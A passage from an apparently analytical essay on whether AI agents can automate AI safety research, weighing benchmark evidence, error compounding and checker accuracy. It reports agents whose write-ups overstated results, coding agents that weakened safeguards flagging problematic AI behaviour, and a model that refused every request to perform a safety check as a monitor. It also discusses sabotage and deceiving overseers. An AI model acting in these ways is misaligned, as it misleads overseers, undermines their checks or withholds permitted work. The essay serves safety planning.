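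Naam is right that real work is messier than a benchmark, but the comparison exaggerates the gap in ability. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation, and researchers may give agents badly described or impossible tasks that a test designer would remove. A person given the same instructions would also fail at some of these tasks. The failures still matter for planning, because agents doing safety research would get the same kinds of messy requests.

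Research also involves more than completing tasks. Epoch AI has divided AI research into six categories and over sixty tasks, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. OpenAI used this scheme to sort its agents' output and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. In OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

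### Inventing methods and choosing experiments

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that models can invent.

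Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had a much more favorable result in *TasteVal*, which tests how well a model chooses experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. It used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

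Both results can be right. In "TasteVal" the researchers had already chosen the questions, and the fixed coding agent took over the engineering. Epoch AI's task required a new idea that beat existing methods, and most new ideas fail. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the two models that failed Epoch AI's test, so a few months of progress may explain part of the difference.

METR found a similar split. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks that required judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Safety research needs both skills because it involves devising tests for dangers that no existing test covers and judging arguments that no experiment can settle.

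Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most benchmarks cannot reveal such failures because they cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results.

The evidence from 2026 supports premise 3 for well-defined coding and experiments, at least with supervision, but not yet for whole research projects. Given how fast the scores are rising, this could change well before March 2028.

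### Ten steps at 90% reliability

Small error rates matter because research steps build on one another. Suppose a project has ten steps, the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, errors are independent, and one wrong step spoils the result. The chance that all ten are right is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

Now suppose a checker examines each step. If it finds an error, the agent tries again once, with the same 90% chance. If the checker rejects the second attempt too, the project stops. The checker never rejects correct work. The result depends on what share of the errors it catches:

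| Share of errors caught | Project is correct | Project finishes with a hidden error | Project stops at a known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no checking) | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| 20% | 43% | 57% | under 1% |
| 80% | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Checking raises the success rate, and a perfect checker also lets the team identify failed projects and start them again. If the checker is weak, most projects still finish with a hidden error, and the team may base a safeguard on the flawed results.

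The retries help less if the agent repeats its mistakes, and an agent that misunderstood the problem will often misunderstand it again. If the second attempt succeeded only 30% of the time, a checker that catches 80% of errors would raise the project's success rate to 45% instead of 75%.

Deliberate errors are worse because they are not independent and the agent may choose ones the checker is likely to miss. Carlsmith lists sabotage by the AI among the ways his plan could fail. EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI, two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. The agents may not have intended sabotage, but the incident is a reason to have something other than the agent check changes to safety systems.

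### Do safeguards block safety research?

Premise 4 fails when a filter cannot distinguish safety research from capabilities research, because both involve training models, building test environments and changing how a model behaves. Fable 5's limits on AI-development requests can therefore send a safety researcher's question to a weaker model. The limits mainly affect independent researchers, who are also best placed to check Anthropic's claims.

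A model's own training can have the same effect. When researchers tried Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's checker, it refused every request to perform the slower safety check. A plan that relies on models to monitor other models has to make sure the monitors will read dangerous material without refusing.

OpenAI's pause is more encouraging. The restrictions sharply reduced reinforcement learning but did not halt all research, and the company moved safety and alignment work to secure environments before it moved other Astra workloads. According to OpenAI's September report, most of the computing power that Astra-class experiments used between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements. Much of this work was on the company's own defenses, so it does not show that alignment research continued as before. Still, unlike outside researchers, who can only ask for an exception,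 a developer can choose which work its own safeguards delay.

Verified access could extend that choice to outside safety researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI already loosen safeguards for vetted users in biology and cybersecurity. But a vetted safety researcher's methods may also help build more capable models, which the limits on AI development are meant to prevent.

### Checkable work and spare attempts

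Supporters of these plans can reply that a model can do useful work without being good at everything, as long as people or programs can check its results and it makes enough attempts to get some right. A model that finds a flaw in a safeguard only 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of finding at least one in 300 independent attempts. The failed attempts cost money but do no harm, since a test shows whether each supposed flaw is real.

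This reply is strong for much of safety research, including attacking safeguards, finding and fixing software flaws, and reproducing experiments. Reinforcement learning has also worked best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so models should keep improving at this kind of work.

How much repeated attempts help depends on why models fail. Two models could both succeed on half of a set of tasks, one by having an even chance on every task and the other by always solving the same half. With four attempts per task and a reliable way to check the results, the first would solve 94% of the tasks and the second would still solve 50%. METR's 50% horizon does not distinguish between the two, so planners would also need to know how often a repeated attempt succeeds after a failure.

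The approach also depends on very accurate checking. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 research ideas, of which 10 are sound. A checker that accepts every sound idea and wrongly accepts 5% of the rest will pass about 60, and only one in six of those will be sound. Producing more ideas does not improve this share. The checker also cannot rely on the agent's own account of its work, which can be misleading, as the write-ups in Epoch AI's experiment were.

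Carlsmith discusses this limit in a later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He separates empirical research, where experiments can test an idea, from conceptual research, where people must judge arguments. Experiments can test whether a new method makes today's models more honest, but they cannot fully test whether it would work on a model able to deceive its overseers, because the test would be unsafe if the method failed. METR's results on philosophical arguments suggest that models are not yet reliable judges of conceptual research either.

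Even so, AI could take over the checkable part and leave people more time for the rest. The benefit depends on how large that part is. If AI can do 60% of a safety project ten times as fast and people must do the remaining 40%, the project takes 46% of the original time, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast. Infinitely fast AI would make it only 2.5 times as fast.

Capabilities research may gain more from the same AI, because higher scores and lower training costs are easy to measure. If 80% of that work is checkable, it would go 3.6 times as fast. These shares are invented, but if safety research is harder to check, automation will by default speed it up less than capabilities research. Carlsmith's plan would then require developers to slow capabilities research or give safety a larger share of people and computing power. Better methods for checking research would also help, and people can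 start developing them before AI can do the research.

### Which priorities hold up

A developer that can control capabilities could train a model for safety research while withholding dangerous skills. Without that control, a model trained to do the research is likely to gain the dangerous skills too. How much of the work people can hand over depends on how consistent the model is. For today's models, the last column is the closest match for open-ended research, while performance on well-defined coding is closer to consistent.

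| Priority | Controllable and consistent | Controllable but inconsistent | Consistent but not controllable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give models safety-research skills before dangerous ones | Yes | Only for checkable work | No | No |
| Hand whole safety projects to AI | Yes | No | Only with strong isolation and monitoring | No |
| Leave hard conceptual problems for later AI | Yes | No | Only if people can contain the later AI | No |
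| Use AI for safety work that people or programs can check | Yes | Yes | Yes, with isolation | Yes, with isolation |
| Prepare defensive tools, tests and data now | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improve ways to check research | Useful | Essential | Useful | Essential |
| Strengthen isolation and monitoring | Useful | Useful | Essential | Essential |
| Prepare laws and agreements for slowing down | Useful | Useful | Essential | Essential |
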